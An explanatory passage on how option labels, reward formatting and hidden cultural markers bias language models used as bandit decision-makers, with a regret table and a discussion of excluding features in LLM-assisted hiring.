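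### When the wording of an option changes the choice

A language model can also favour an option because of its name. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among three arms with fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one version, the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the rewards. In another, the researchers swapped the labels of the best and worst arms. A third version used random six-character strings as labels. The table shows regret over ten turns, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst.

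| Who chose | Labels match | Labels swapped | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

UCB receives only the rewards, so the labels don't affect it. It tries each arm once and then stays with the best. The language models often followed the labels and never discovered the better arm. Each figure for a language model averages only ten runs, so small differences mean little, but a change from 0.00 to 0.79 is far too large to be chance. Gemini was harder to mislead, except when it recommended clothes for given weather, where its regret rose from 0.07 when the suitable clothes had the highest reward to 0.56 when the unsuitable ones did.

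A warning that labels might be misleading helped much less than an instruction to explore. In the clothing task with swapped rank labels, the warning lowered Qwen's regret from 0.90 to 0.78, and adding "Make sure to explore" lowered it to 0.19. When the labels were accurate, the warning and the instruction together raised its regret from 0.01 to 0.17.

Even the way the rewards were written affected OLMo's choices. Subtracting 100 from every reward doesn't affect UCB's choices, because the differences between the arms stay the same. But in the same task with swapped labels, the subtraction reduced OLMo's regret from 1.00 to 0.38, because OLMo explored more after a negative number. An audit of a language model therefore covers only the prompt format the auditor tested.

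### Excluding a feature from text

After a column is deleted from a numerical bandit's input, changing that column cannot change the bandit's choice. A language model may receive the same information as text rather than in a column, and any of that text can affect its choice, including a name, a hobby or a sentence in a reference. Excluding a feature then means removing or scrambling every passage that reveals it.

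Scrambling works only if the new labels are temporary. If an employer replaced each group's name with a random code but never changed the code, the model could still form a stereotype about it from early results. The models in the hiring game formed stereotypes about "Tufa" and "Weki" even though those words are meaningless. The employer would have to issue new codes in every round, remove group names from the record of past decisions, and shuffle the applicants so that their position did not become a substitute label.

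Random labels do not make a model explore. In the farming and clothing tasks, OLMo's regret with random labels was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from picking one arm at random and never switching. The label no longer determines which arm the model prefers, but an early choice can still keep the model from trying the others.

Information about someone's background is harder to remove from real résumés than from examples with invented labels. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 language models on anonymised résumés that contain subtle cultural markers. Each model chooses between a résumé with markers and a neutral version with the same qualifications, so a fair model would choose each version half the time. This test can detect the influence of the markers the researchers added, but nobody can list every phrase that might indicate someone's background.

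Removing more text also removes evidence of ability. If an applicant chaired a women's engineering society, deleting the line hides her leadership experience. Rewriting it as "chaired an engineering society" keeps most of that information, but someone has to make that judgement for every line. A language model doing the rewriting could introduce its own biases.

An employer could instead use the language model only to extract an agreed list of facts, such as years of experience, and let a numerical bandit make the choice. The bandit could not respond to anything outside that list. The auditor would still need to rerun the extraction with different names and wording, because the model might report more experience for one applicant than for another with the same work history, and the bandit would treat the biased number like any other.
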